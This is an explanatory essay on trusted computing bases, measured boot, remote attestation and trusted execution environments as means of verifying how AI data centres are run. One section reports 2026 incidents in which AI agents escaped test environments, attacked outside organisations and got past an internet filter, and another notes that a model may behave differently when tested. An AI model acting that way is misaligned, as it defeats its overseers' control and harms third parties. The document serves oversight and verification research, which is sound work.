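# Trusted computing bases and open, verifiable computing platforms for governing advanced AI

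## What a trusted computing base is, and why AI governance needs one

A trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure could make a computer system's security claims false. The claims should still hold if anything outside the TCB crashes, contains bugs or is compromised by an attacker. The idea comes from American military computing of the 1970s, and engineers now apply it to phones, bank cards and cloud servers. It matters for AI governance because AI companies and governments may have to show outsiders how they use their computers, and that evidence is only as reliable as the hardware, firmware and software that produce it.

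In security engineering, a component is "trusted" if its failure can break the system's security, whether or not anyone has good grounds for relying on it. This differs from ordinary speech, in which a trusted person has usually earned that trust. A badly written driver with access to all of a machine's memory is trusted in the engineering sense, and so is a chip from a factory that no outsider has visited. A large trusted base is therefore undesirable, so engineers first try to shrink it and then look for evidence that the remaining components are trustworthy.

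Which parts of a machine belong to its trusted computing base (TCB) depends on what the machine is supposed to guarantee, so somebody has to state that guarantee first. Suppose a web shop runs on a shared server. If the guarantee is that one user's programs cannot read another user's files, the operating system has to enforce it and the shop's software is outside the TCB. If the guarantee is that no customer can see another customer's orders, the shop's software is inside the TCB, because a bug in it could expose orders even when the operating system works correctly.

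### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), writing for a panel of specialists, reported in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that no commercially available system could do this safely, because the designers had guarded against accidents but not malice. The panel worried most about a user with a legitimate account who writes programs to seize control of the operating system.

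Its answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. The list is easiest to picture as a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson set three requirements: nobody can tamper with the mechanism, it always runs, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Textbooks now usually give four, under the acronym NEAT:

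- **Non-bypassable:** no route to the data goes around the mechanism.
- **Evaluable:** people can analyse and test it, and know that they have covered everything.
- **Always invoked:** it runs on every request, including requests from privileged programs.
- **Tamper-proof:** no attacker can alter the mechanism itself.

The requirements are in tension, as Anderson showed with the HIS 635, a Honeywell computer of the time, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory. But to read a disk or print, the program had to call on GCOS, and most of GCOS ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. GCOS itself did not qualify as the reference monitor either, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for a complete analysis, and attack teams had already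 broken into it.

Anderson also considered attack teams weak evidence of security. Every known team had succeeded in breaking in so far, but if one failed, the system's security would still be unknown. Most of the case for a small base rests on this point. Testing can find holes, but only examining the whole mechanism can give grounds for thinking that none are left.

### Design principles and the Orange Book

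Saltzer and Schroeder turned this kind of experience into eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). According to the retrospective *Security Design Principles* (2012), the list grew out of five principles that Saltzer had drawn a year earlier from Multics, an early time-sharing system.

"Economy of mechanism" means keeping a design as small and simple as possible. This matters for security because an error that opens an unwanted path to data can go unnoticed in normal use, when nobody tries that path, whereas users notice ordinary bugs and complain. Saltzer and Schroeder named two ways to find such errors, reading the software line by line and physically examining the hardware, and both are practical only when the design is small. "Least privilege", which gives each program only the access its job requires, also helps by reducing the number of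 programs an auditor has to read.

The principle of "open design" holds that protection should depend on the secrecy of keys and passwords, which people can guard and replace, and never on attackers' ignorance of how the mechanism works. Reviewers can then study the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check for themselves that it is adequate. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged in a footnote that people used to military security disagreed. Some of them accepted that a system should survive disclosure but still wanted to keep the design secret, because secrecy makes attacks harder and more likely to be detected. That position is reasonable for an owner who only has to convince himself that the system is secure, but much less useful to someone who has to convince a stranger.

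The Department of Defense made "trusted computing base" (TCB) an official term in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, issued in 1983 and reissued as a standard in 1985. Known as the Orange Book, it is part of the series called *The Rainbow Books*. Its glossary defines a TCB as all the protection mechanisms in a system, "including hardware, firmware, and software", that together enforce a security policy. The department wanted to grade commercial products, many of which were too large to meet Anderson's third requirement, so it let the term cover everything that enforces the policy, even if that is the entire computer.

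One consequence of that decision, which people still overlook, is that every system that makes a security claim has a TCB, so having one is no achievement. Most TCBs are enormous. The Orange Book's grades took size into account. When a vendor had added security to an existing product, the TCB spread over most of the system, evaluators could do little except test it, and the product went into a lower class. The higher classes were for systems whose structure allowed evaluators to analyze them. Later certification schemes replaced the Orange Book, but its definition of a TCB is still used.

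### The layers of a machine

A server in an AI data centre consists of layers, most of which start one after another when the power comes on:

1. The **chip**, whose circuits carry out every instruction.
2. The **boot ROM**, a small program that the manufacturer fixes permanently in the chip and that runs before anything else. It often serves as the root of trust, the first component in a chain of checks, which nothing earlier in the chain checks.
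3. The **firmware**, which sets up memory, storage and network cards, and which the manufacturer can update.
4. The **bootloader**, which finds the operating system and loads it.
5. The **kernel**, the core of the operating system, which decides which program may use which memory and devices.
6. The **hypervisor**, which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. On cloud servers it usually starts before the customers' kernels and sits underneath them.
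7. The **application**, here the program that receives users' requests, runs them through an AI model and returns the answers.
8. The **accelerators**, the specialised chips that do most of the model's arithmetic. Each has firmware of its own, so they form a second stack beside the first.

A lower layer can normally read or change whatever runs above it, so the trusted computing base for a claim about an application includes the rest of the stack beneath it. This was tolerable for an organisation that owned its machines. *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, an undated blog post by a developer of certificate software, points out that cloud computing removed the assumption of ownership. A cloud customer may write a very small and careful program, but somebody else runs the hypervisor, the firmware and the building.

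Two cryptographic tools connect the layers. The first is a hash, a short number of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

A digital signature is a number that the holder of a secret key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder signed exactly that message, but cannot use that key to produce a signature.

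*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) describes how manufacturers combine secure boot with a chain of trust. In secure boot, the manufacturer signs the firmware and stores its public key in the chip's read-only memory, and the chip runs only firmware with a valid signature. In a chain of trust, each stage also hashes the next one before handing over control, and the hardware records the hash, which is called a measurement. A machine can later send a signed report of its measurements to a distant party, a process called remote attestation. No earlier stage checks the root of the chain. Manufacturers can make the root hard to alter by fixing it in hardware, but then they can't repair it, so Ruiloba Portilla advises keeping it as small and simple as possible.

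### Open, verifiable and secure

Openness, verifiability and security are different properties of such a system, though people often treat them as one. A system is open if its makers publish the design, verifiable if an outsider can check that the system in use matches the design, and secure if it resists attack.

A cloud company that advertises a well-known open-source kernel offers openness without verifiability. Customers can read the source code but can't tell whether the company's servers run that code or a modified copy. The argument for open design is therefore incomplete, because reading a design can convince a sceptic about the design but not about the machine that is supposed to implement it.

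A system can also be verifiable without being secure. For example, a server might correctly prove to an outsider that it runs a particular published version of a kernel, even though that version has a known vulnerability. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests from Apple devices, is a subtler case. According to *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, Apple enters every production build in a public log, and the devices communicate only with servers whose measurements match the log. This is a strong check on which software runs, but it doesn't show whether the hardware would withstand an attack by someone with physical access and laboratory equipment.

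The military tradition supplies the remaining combination, a system that is secure but whose security outsiders cannot verify. A cipher machine with a secret design may resist every attack anyone tries on it, and its owner may have excellent reasons to trust it but be unable to share them with a foreign inspector. Governance therefore requires both security and evidence of it that can be shared with other parties.

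### What outsiders can check today

At present regulators, customers and rival governments mostly learn what an AI company does with its computers from the company. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, looked at the rules in three jurisdictions. The EU puts extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A US executive order of 2023 set up similar reporting, until a new administration revoked it in January 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with the developers. In all three, Ansari found, officials rely on computing figures that the developers supply, and none has an independent technical means of confirming that a figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant training run. (Ansari wrote in April 2026, before the EU's powers to enforce its rules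 on these models took effect in August.)

Customers can't check what they are getting either. Ruiloba Portilla observes that a company could secretly replace the model in a contract with a cheaper one, and that an employee could rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour in every conversation. Outsiders also can't confirm that the model on sale is the one that passed the safety tests. Any given company may well do none of this, but outsiders can't distinguish it from one that does, which is a problem for honest companies too.

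Suppose a company claims that *this data centre serves only model M, behind safety filter F*. M is a particular set of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. F is a program that blocks dangerous requests and answers. The company making the claim is the prover, and a stranger checking it is the verifier. The stranger needs all of the following to be true.

| Layer | What has to be true |
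|---|---|
| Chip | The circuits follow the design that reviewers examined, with no hidden mode that lets the operator read or change memory |
| Boot ROM | The first program to run is the one reviewers examined, and it hashes the firmware before starting it |
| Firmware | It contains no back door, and no part of it can alter memory after the checks are over |
| Bootloader | It loads only software whose hash is on the verifier's list |
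| Kernel and hypervisor | No other program can reach the model's memory or open a network connection that avoids F |
| Application | It loads weights whose hash matches M, and passes every request and every answer through F |
| Accelerators | They run genuine firmware and compute M's answers from the inputs that F allowed |
| The building | No machine that could serve a model is missing from the company's list |

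F is roughly a reference monitor. The Orange Book called such a component a "front-end security filter" and listed it as one possible form of a TCB. The table can establish that F is tamper-proof, always invoked and impossible to bypass. The fourth requirement, that F can be analysed completely, is harder to meet. If F is itself a neural network, nobody currently knows how to do this, so the stranger may be certain that F is running without knowing whether it works.

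Specifying M is a smaller difficulty. A hash identifies one exact set of weights, so even trivial retraining produces a new hash and requires a new approval. A new system prompt can also change the model's behaviour without changing the hash, so a sensible version of the claim would cover the prompt as well.

The hardest part of the claim to verify is "only", because each server can, at best, give evidence about itself. Even with perfect reports from a thousand servers, another hundred in the next room could be running something else. Assurance that the prover has left out no significant computation is called completeness, and no layer inside a machine provides it.

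### Three adversaries

Anderson's panel wrote principles that assumed adequate physical security and properly working hardware. This was reasonable when the Air Force owned the machine and the suspected attacker was a user at a terminal, but in AI governance the suspected attacker is often the machine's owner. *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* cites a rule that Scott Culp of Microsoft published in 2000: a computer to which a bad actor has unrestricted physical access is no longer your computer. How much this matters depends on who the bad actor is, and Ansari classifies bad actors by their resources.

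A company that cuts corners to save money or meet a deadline will mostly work through software, by modifying firmware where the boot checks are weak or by disguising one kind of computation as another. Ansari thinks existing techniques can in principle deal with this, and Nvidia's H100 accelerator already has some form of signed firmware and hardware root of trust. Against such a company, the trusted computing base can include an ordinary commercial chip, even one with a secret design, because the chip's maker is a third party with little reason to help one customer cheat. This reasoning fails if the company designs its own accelerators, as Google does.

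A well-funded criminal group, perhaps in a country that won't prosecute it, can attack the chip physically. With commercially available equipment, it can measure the chip's power consumption to work out a secret key, or disturb the voltage at the right instant so that the chip skips a check. A correct logical design is no longer enough, because the base now has to include the chip's electrical behaviour. The chip needs circuits that leak nothing useful and detectors for tampering, which take up space and design effort. Criminals may also break into an honest company's machines from outside, in which case the company and the verifier both want a base with as few exploitable flaws as possible.

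A state with physical control of the machines can open chips, rewire them with an ion beam and read signals off the circuits with microscopic probes. Ansari argues that these attacks don't scale, because doing this to thousands of chips individually would be impractical, and worries more that a state could plant a back door in an entire production run during design, packaging or manufacture. The trusted computing base then has to include the design files and the factory. Ansari thinks it is unrealistic to require hardware that no state can break, and would settle for hardware that shows evidence of tampering, an approach used in International Atomic Energy Agency inspections.

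The argument about scale seems right where each chip must be attacked separately, but it is weaker where one successful attack can be reused. Attestation depends on a private key inside the chip, and Ruiloba Portilla notes that anyone who extracts the key can forge the reports. A state that extracted one chip's key might then forge reports for any number of other machines, unless the verifier also counts the chips and ties each report to one of them. A trusted computing base that served rival states would also have to consist of parts that each side could inspect for itself, because a government asked to install a rival's checking hardware has as much reason to fear a back door as the rival has to fear cheating.

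## The argument that a verifiable base would make advanced AI safer

Since at least 2015, a number of writers have argued that nobody can make advanced AI safe on computers that nobody can check. They include AI researchers, security engineers and people from the blockchain industry, and they worry about different dangers. Most of them rely on some version of this reasoning:

1. Rules on AI have force only if somebody can check compliance.
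2. The checks run on computers.
3. A check is no more reliable than the computer beneath it.
4. The people who would have to rely on today's computers cannot inspect them.
5. Engineers can build open, inspectable computers in time.

The conclusion is that building such computers would make advanced AI safer, but this doesn't quite follow from the five premises. They could all be true even if the rules were useless or nobody had agreed on any, so the argument also needs the assumption that there are rules worth checking. The main objections are to that assumption.

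### Why rules need checks, and checks need sound computers

By 2020 many AI companies had published ethical principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders could rarely tell whether a company followed its own. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) compares this with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technology, laws and institutions behind its safety claims, not because of its publicity. The paper therefore calls for AI developers to make "verifiable claims", falsifiable statements that evidence can show to be likely or unlikely, which is a lower bar than mathematical proof. It also argues that developers who can't tell whether their rivals are cutting corners on safety feel pressure to do the same, and that reliable claims about safety work would reduce that pressure.

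Hardware was only one of their sources of evidence, alongside institutions such as outside auditors and software such as audit logs. The first two premises are therefore too strong if "check" means a technical check, because a whistleblower can expose a broken rule and an inspector can count racks of chips without relying on anything the suspect's computers report.

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann approached the computers themselves through arms control. They considered the dangers of advanced AI and of advanced nanotechnology, the precise control of matter at the molecular scale, which they thought was decades away. Nuclear facilities are large, and satellites can see some of them, but a few people in a small laboratory might make a molecular weapon. Monitoring every such laboratory would amount to a surveillance state if people ran it. They therefore suggested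 automated monitors that would reveal nothing to any human unless they detected something that met criteria agreed in advance.

A country that accepted such monitors would be trusting software to raise the alarm when it should and only then. Peterson and colleagues therefore required secure foundations and an open design, because they thought the public would not trust the system without them. They applied the same reasoning to AI. Any mechanism that holds an AI system to agreed rules depends on the security of the platform it runs on, and a capable AI will often be able to find that platform's flaws.

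There are ways around the third premise, though at present they add a lot of overhead. A verifier can compare results from machines with unrelated makers, or ask for a cryptographic proof that a computation was correct, which removes the need to trust the prover's hardware. Flashbots, a research organisation that works on the Ethereum blockchain, gave a rough estimate of the overhead of such proofs in *Zero Trust Execution Environments*, written soon after Apple announced its private AI servers. For one common hash function, the best proof systems ran about 5,000 times slower than Intel's secure hardware. As long as proofs for large AI workloads are anywhere near that slow, most checks will depend on the computer they run on.

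### Machines that outsiders cannot inspect

In January 2015 many leading AI researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. As an example of promising security work, an attached paper on research priorities mentioned SAFE, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA to build hardware and software that would rule out common kinds of flaw. Rufo Guerreschi replied line by line in the Trustless Computing Association's *IT security research needs for artificial intelligence and machine super-intelligence* (2015). He thought the research priorities paper greatly overrated both the most secure computing systems of the time and those engineers were planning.

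One of Guerreschi's objections was to the phrase "freedom from bugs". A deliberate back door isn't a bug, and reviewers often can't tell the two apart. He wanted systems that could withstand attackers ready to spend tens or even hundreds of millions of euros on subverting a single critical component, by legal or illegal means. He therefore demanded that the public be able to audit every critical part, from standard setting to processor design and factory supervision. He wrote that no existing system or standard allowed this. He asked for evidence that the auditors' skill and effort were in proportion to the system's complexity, rather than for perfection.

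Guerreschi also warned against taking guidance from DARPA and similar programmes, because American intelligence agencies had secretly weakened security standards before. A foreign government relying on the machine has much more reason to share this suspicion than an American regulator does.

Project Sovereign, a group designing open chips, makes a narrower case. The Foresight Institute's *Project Sovereign* (2026) summarises the group's argument that AI increasingly runs on hardware nobody can independently verify, and that users should be able to confirm a chip runs as intended without trusting its manufacturer or a cloud provider. One member, Quintus Kilbourn, describes himself as a researcher at Flashbots in a conference biography, Devcon's *Quintus Kilbourn*, and Flashbots published the fuller version of the argument.

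Flashbots graded existing secure hardware by what an attacker can access. Servers use the fast kind, the trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's operator. Trusted and untrusted programs share the processor and its fast memory, and researchers have repeatedly exploited this to extract secrets remotely. Makers of server TEEs also do not count attackers with physical access among the threats they defend against, so customers still have to trust the cloud company. Smart cards and similar chips resist both kinds of attack better but are far too slow for AI.

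Flashbots knew of only one product designed with a dishonest supplier in mind. Users of other products must assume that the chip contains no malicious circuit, that nobody at the factory kept a copy of its secret keys, and that the maker's certificate service certifies only genuine chips. But Flashbots considered malicious circuits much less worrying in the near future than remote or physical attacks, so better protection against known attacks probably matters more to ordinary customers than an open design. Flashbots made a stronger economic argument about suppliers, which is that a business building on such hardware can use only the few cloud companies and chip makers its customers already trust.

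Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, made the broadest case in *The importance of full-stack openness and verifiability* (September 2025). He argued that digital systems now run so much of health care, finance and government that closed ones invite abuse. He wanted openness and verifiability at every layer from the chip to the application, but accepted that this was unrealistic for all computing and proposed starting where it matters most.

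None of these writers shows that designs must be published to be inspected. A law could require chip makers to open their designs to independent experts under a confidentiality agreement. That might satisfy a domestic regulator, but it probably wouldn't satisfy a rival state unless its own experts could take part.

### Whether engineers can build them in time

Tegmark and Omohundro made the most ambitious proposal in *Provably safe systems* (2023). Each program would carry a mathematical proof that it meets a stated specification, and "provably compliant hardware" would check the proof before running the program. AI accelerators would not run uncertified code, manufacturers would not sell accelerators that lacked the check, and DNA synthesisers would not operate without a proof of safety.

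Proofs are attractive because an adversary's intelligence doesn't help it prove something false. They are also much easier to check than to find, and one general-purpose checker is only 300 lines of Python. If the hardware beneath it is sound, such a checker allows a very small trusted base. An untrusted AI could write both the program and the proof, as long as it did not write the checker.

Tegmark and Omohundro claimed that this is the only path to controllable AI at or above human level. They relied on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in every model of a formal theory has a proof. Since computers have finitely many states, they reasoned, a safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a powerful AI may find out how. But a proof may exist and be too long for anyone to find. The theorem also applies to a formal description of a machine, which may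 leave out physical attacks such as heating the chip or disturbing its voltage. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that some components of their plan did not yet exist. Their list of open problems includes a workable formal theory of compliant hardware and proofs that sensors would detect every physically possible attack.

Progress on the software side has been fast. Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that AI systems asked to write code with a proof succeeded 82% of the time in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The success rate for automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. These figures date from November 2025, and AI models have improved since.

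Hardware is a harder case, and even good software may not be adopted in time. According to Peterson and colleagues, most of the techniques for secure computing have existed since the 1960s and 1970s, but a multi-trillion-dollar industry had already built on other foundations. They expected companies to respond to a major breach by spending even more on familiar methods that don't work, because those methods count as best practice. They hoped a secure system could grow alongside the old one until it was large enough to replace it, as personal computers did with mainframes.

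The evidence on open chips is mixed. To turn a logical design into a layout, engineers need a process design kit (PDK), the factory's building blocks and rules. *Trust Everything*, a personal research note, reports that the available open kits go down to 130 nanometres, about where closed hardware was twenty years ago. But I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, reports that the standards body GlobalPlatform has released Pavona, a collection of open designs. It includes two roots of trust that have already gone to manufacture, one on TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

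Neither of those designs is an AI accelerator, and publishing a design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) proposes combining open designs with images of the finished chip and keys derived from random variations in each chip. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* reviewed the defences against sabotage in design and production, found that none was sufficient alone, and recommended concentrating on the most critical chips. The fifth premise therefore looks plausible for a small security processor, but implausible for at least some years for an open accelerator that could compete with Nvidia's. Proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees make use of this difference by placing a small auditable processor beside a commercial AI chip.

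### What each benefit requires

Proponents promise three benefits, but not all of them depend much on outsiders being able to inspect the base. A company that wants to keep AI agents inside a test environment, or keep its weights away from thieves, is protecting its own machines for its own sake. It needs a base with few exploitable flaws but doesn't have to convince anyone else that the base is secure, so it could buy closed hardware from a supplier it trusts.

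Brundage and colleagues thought a guarantee that a model never leaves a particular chip would be particularly promising. When they wrote, secure enclaves (another name for TEEs) existed on general-purpose processors but not on specialised AI chips, and they warned that each new chip design might need further investment. Large models now run across many chips, so the guarantee would have to cover all of them and the connections between them. It would also have to be in place before the model leaked. Tegmark and Omohundro recalled that when Meta gave academic researchers access to a language model, the weights leaked within a week. After that, only limits built into other people's hardware could restrict the model's use, and such limits require rules that apply to everybody.

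Making developers accountable requires checks by outsiders, so it depends on all of the first four premises. Complete openness may be unnecessary if a regulator can inspect designs confidentially. Some companies may want such checks for commercial reasons. Ammann and Dalrymple argue in IFP's *Faster AI diffusion through hardware based verification* that data centres could prove to customers that nobody had altered or sabotaged their workloads, while keeping those workloads private.

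For rival states to make credible agreements, every premise must hold in its strongest form, and each side needs some assurance that the other has declared all its machines. Ammann and Dalrymple also expect that verification would let a country export AI chips widely while keeping detailed guarantees about their use. A foreign buyer would then need more than the seller's word that the mechanism behind these guarantees wasn't also a hidden off switch.

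Peterson and colleagues pointed out that if two rivals agree on the design of a shared defence system, the one ready to deploy first may be tempted to attack, and fear of this gives the other a reason to move sooner. They favoured simultaneous deployment but saw no simple answer. Good verification might reduce the fear by showing each government what the other was running, but no verifiable base would remove the advantage of going first.

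### The containment failures of 2026

During 2026, AI agents got out of environments where OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or training them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated a July case in which hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Also in July, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot.

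Whether a better base would have helped depends on how the agents got out. If an agent exploited a flaw in the isolation software, a small kernel with a proof of correctness might have prevented the escape, because the flaw might not have existed. But if the staff left a network connection open by mistake, the kernel would still have enforced that setting. A proof about a kernel shows that it applies the access rules it is given, but nobody can prove from the code that the staff intended those rules.

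A verified base could still catch some configuration mistakes. The measurement the hardware records before a test can cover the network settings as well as the programs, and the test can be set to start only if that measurement matches an approved value. This would stop a run if somebody had accidentally changed a setting, but not if the approved settings were wrong.

The incidents arguably support the case for accountability more strongly. A company that has had an escape will promise stronger isolation. With attestation, outsiders could check that the promised configuration was in use, and logs that the agents could not alter would give investigators a reliable record if the isolation failed again. The incidents also give some support to Peterson and colleagues' prediction that attack software would search for unknown flaws while in contact with its target. They did not expect today's software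 to survive such attacks.

### Knowing the code without knowing the model

The most serious objection is that knowing exactly which code is running does little to show whether a model is safe, because a perfect base would run a dangerous model as correctly as a safe one. If an operator claims that its data centre serves only model M, behind safety filter F, attestation can establish that the weights have the right hash, but nobody can predict what the model will do by reading the weights.

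Tegmark and Omohundro accept this and propose, in effect, to stop deploying neural networks. An AI would learn as it does now, and other tools would then translate what it had learned into ordinary code with proofs attached. They call this idea controversial and worry that only an AI at the human level or above might be able to carry it out, which could be too late. Tegmark has since conjectured that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with the network's intelligence. People would also have to write the specifications. Nobody knows how to write a formal one for "don't drive humanity extinct", although simpler requirements, such as keeping anyone without valid credentials out of a computer, are easy to state formally.

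A more modest reply is that many useful rules don't require anyone to understand the model, such as a limit on the size of a training run or a ban on copying weights out of a building. One of the proposal's authors defended it along these lines in the comments on *Provably safe AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, saying the big gain is that even powerful systems would obey rules that humanity selects.

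Attestation can also connect safety tests to the system that people use. Suppose independent evaluators spend months testing M behind F. Their findings protect the public only if the company then runs the same M and F, which attestation can confirm. If the evaluators missed something, or if M behaves differently when it is being tested, attestation will give false reassurance about every server that runs M and F. This reply seems sound to me, but it supports a weaker conclusion than proponents usually draw, which is that a verifiable base makes safety evidence more useful but cannot supply it.

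### Whether verification is any use without agreed rules

Verifiers need rules to check compliance against, and governments have agreed on very few for AI. Brundage and colleagues conceded at the outset that being able to check developers' claims would not be enough. They wrote that some important claims can't be checked at all, and that governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

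Tegmark and Omohundro compare their scheme with the regulation of medicines, in which a company must satisfy government-appointed experts before selling a drug. Society would agree on safety standards for AI, and hardware would enforce them automatically. They take that agreement for granted, though it is the hardest political step. The standards would also have to be far more exact than those for drugs, because experts can weigh an ambiguous clinical trial, but a chip can only accept or reject a program.

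Verification can come before the rules. A developer can make a claim voluntarily and let customers check it, and Brundage and colleagues expected better tools to let users and policymakers make more specific demands. Negotiators are also more likely to accept a limit if they can tell whether the other side is observing it. A new chip takes years to design, manufacture and install, so if engineers waited for a treaty, the hardware would arrive long after the signing.

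Building the hardware first is also risky, because hardware that can enforce any rule will also enforce bad ones, including rules its designers would have opposed. Before the chips are installed, the designers need to settle who may change the rules.

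## How a machine proves what software it is running

Checking whether an AI data centre follows its rules begins with finding out which software its machines have loaded. The evidence comes from measurements and remote attestation, which the first section outlined. Asking the software itself doesn't help, because a modified program can give the same answers as the original.

### Measured boot

When the power comes on, the processor runs the boot ROM, which in this example is the root of trust. The ROM hashes the firmware, passes the hash to a protected register, and only then starts the firmware. The firmware does the same for the bootloader, and the bootloader for the kernel. Engineers call this procedure measured boot. On many servers the registers sit in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. Software can't write a value of its choice into such a register. It can only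 submit a hash, and the hardware then applies this rule:

**new register = H(old register || H(next component))**

H is the hash function, and || joins two values end to end. The register starts at a fixed value, normally zero, and returns to it only when the machine restarts. It stays the same size no matter how many components the machine records.

A TPM has a set of these registers. Distrust, a security firm developing an operating system for attested servers, lists their usual contents. Register 0 covers the firmware's code, register 4 covers the bootloader, and register 9 covers the files a common bootloader reads, including the kernel. A verifier who finds an unexpected value can therefore tell roughly which layer has changed.

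Real hashes are too long for arithmetic on paper, so suppose that a hash is a number from 00 to 96 and that one register covers all three stages. The machine updates the register by writing its old value and the new hash side by side as a four-digit number, dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder. The approved firmware, bootloader and kernel have the hashes 17, 42 and 88. The register starts at 00, so after the firmware it holds 17. Appending the bootloader's hash gives 1742, which leaves a remainder of 93. Appending the kernel's hash gives 9388, which leaves 76, the value the verifier expects.

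| What the machine started | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved firmware, bootloader, kernel | 17 | 93 | 76 |
| The same, but with an altered bootloader whose hash is 43 | 17 | 94 | 79 |
| Approved components, but with the kernel before the bootloader | 17 | 42 | 71 |

The altered bootloader changes the final value to 79, even though the kernel is the approved one, because the stage 3 calculation uses the wrong value from stage 2.

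The altered bootloader still runs, and it is now responsible for hashing the kernel, so it can load a malicious kernel and submit the approved hash, 88. This doesn't help the attacker, because the register already holds 94 and will still end at 79. To get back to 76, the bootloader would have to submit a number that cancels out its own hash. In the toy version this is easy (85 works), but with a real hash function nobody knows a practical way to find such a number. The protection depends on the firmware recording the bootloader before starting it. If the altered bootloader ran first and recorded itself, it would submit 42.

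Each update starts from the previous result, so the final value depends on the order of the stages, which a simple sum of the hashes would not. Verifiers need to know the order because a program can interfere with whatever starts after it. For example, if a filter starts before a server opens its network connection, every request can be made to pass through it, but if the connection opens first, some requests may arrive before the filter is running.

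No register protects against a boot ROM that submits false values. Such a ROM could submit 17, 42 and 88 and then run any software. The verifier therefore needs another source of assurance about the ROM, usually the manufacturer.

### Secure boot blocks, measured boot records

Secure boot blocks unsigned code, whereas measured boot lets any code run and records what ran. People often confuse the two, partly because many machines, including Nvidia's H100 accelerator, do both.

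Secure boot protects an owner against intruders, but it gives a remote verifier no evidence of what software is running. It also accepts any software ever signed with the signing key, including old versions with known flaws, unless the manufacturer has revoked them. An AI company that holds the key for its own servers can sign a version of its software that lacks filter F, and secure boot will let it start. Measured boot would expose the substitution to anyone who checked the register, although it wouldn't prevent it. The two can support each other, and one of the TPM's registers records whether secure boot was switched on.

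### From a register to a signed report

A register inside a machine is of little use to someone in another country, so the machine has to send its contents in a form that the operator can't forge. A typical remote attestation goes like this:

1. The verifier picks a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the machine.
2. The chip puts the nonce, the measurements and the version numbers of its own security firmware into a report. It signs the report with a private key tied to that chip (a later section deals with where such keys come from).
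3. The machine returns the report together with a chain of certificates. On AMD's server processors, AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the key of the individual chip.
4. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates up to the root key, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with the values it expects.

Without the nonce, an operator could save a report from when the machine was running approved software and send it again later. The verifier also has to know that it is communicating with the machine that produced the report. Otherwise the operator could pass along a genuine report from a server running approved software while a different server read the traffic. To prevent this, the attested software can put a hash of its encryption key, along with the nonce, in the 64 bytes that AMD's and Intel's reports reserve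 for extra data. The verifier then encrypts its messages with that key.

AMD derives the chip's signing key partly from the version of the security firmware, so a chip has a different key for each version. AMD's certificate states which version a key belongs to. Firmware at one version can compute the keys for older versions but not for newer ones, so an operator who reinstalls an older, flawed version can't produce a valid signature for the current one, provided that the verifier checks the version in the certificate.

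Flashbots' *ZTEE* describes an arrangement in which an attestation service, often run by the chip's maker, examines the report instead of the verifier. The service looks up the chip's public key in a database compiled during manufacture and issues a certificate if everything matches. This is convenient, but it means the verifier also has to trust the service.

The verifier also needs a source for the expected values in step 4. If the operator supplies the hash, a match shows only that the operator is running what it says it is running. To connect the hash to source code that people have read, the verifier needs a reproducible build, which the next section explains.

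### What a trusted execution environment adds

A boot record shows how a machine started, but it doesn't stop the operator from reading or changing memory afterwards. To rely on the record, a verifier must also examine everything beneath the application, including the operator's hypervisor. Trusted execution environments (TEEs), which isolate software from the machine's operator, address both problems.

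Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper on servers that apply AI to users' private messages, takes its definition from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. That definition requires that outsiders, including the machine's owner, be unable to view or alter the data in use or alter the code.

Meta uses AMD's version, SEV-SNP. A separate security processor inside the chip generates an encryption key for each virtual machine, and the memory controller encrypts data on its way to main memory. A hypervisor that reads this memory gets only ciphertext. Encryption alone would let a hypervisor swap blocks or restore old ones, so SEV-SNP makes the encryption depend on each block's physical address and keeps a table of which virtual machine owns which page of memory. The hypervisor can still shut the virtual machine down, and it can see which parts of memory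 the machine uses, which sometimes reveals information about the data.

The trusted computing base for a claim about secrecy or integrity therefore excludes the hypervisor. This is the main exception to the rule that a base includes every layer beneath the application.

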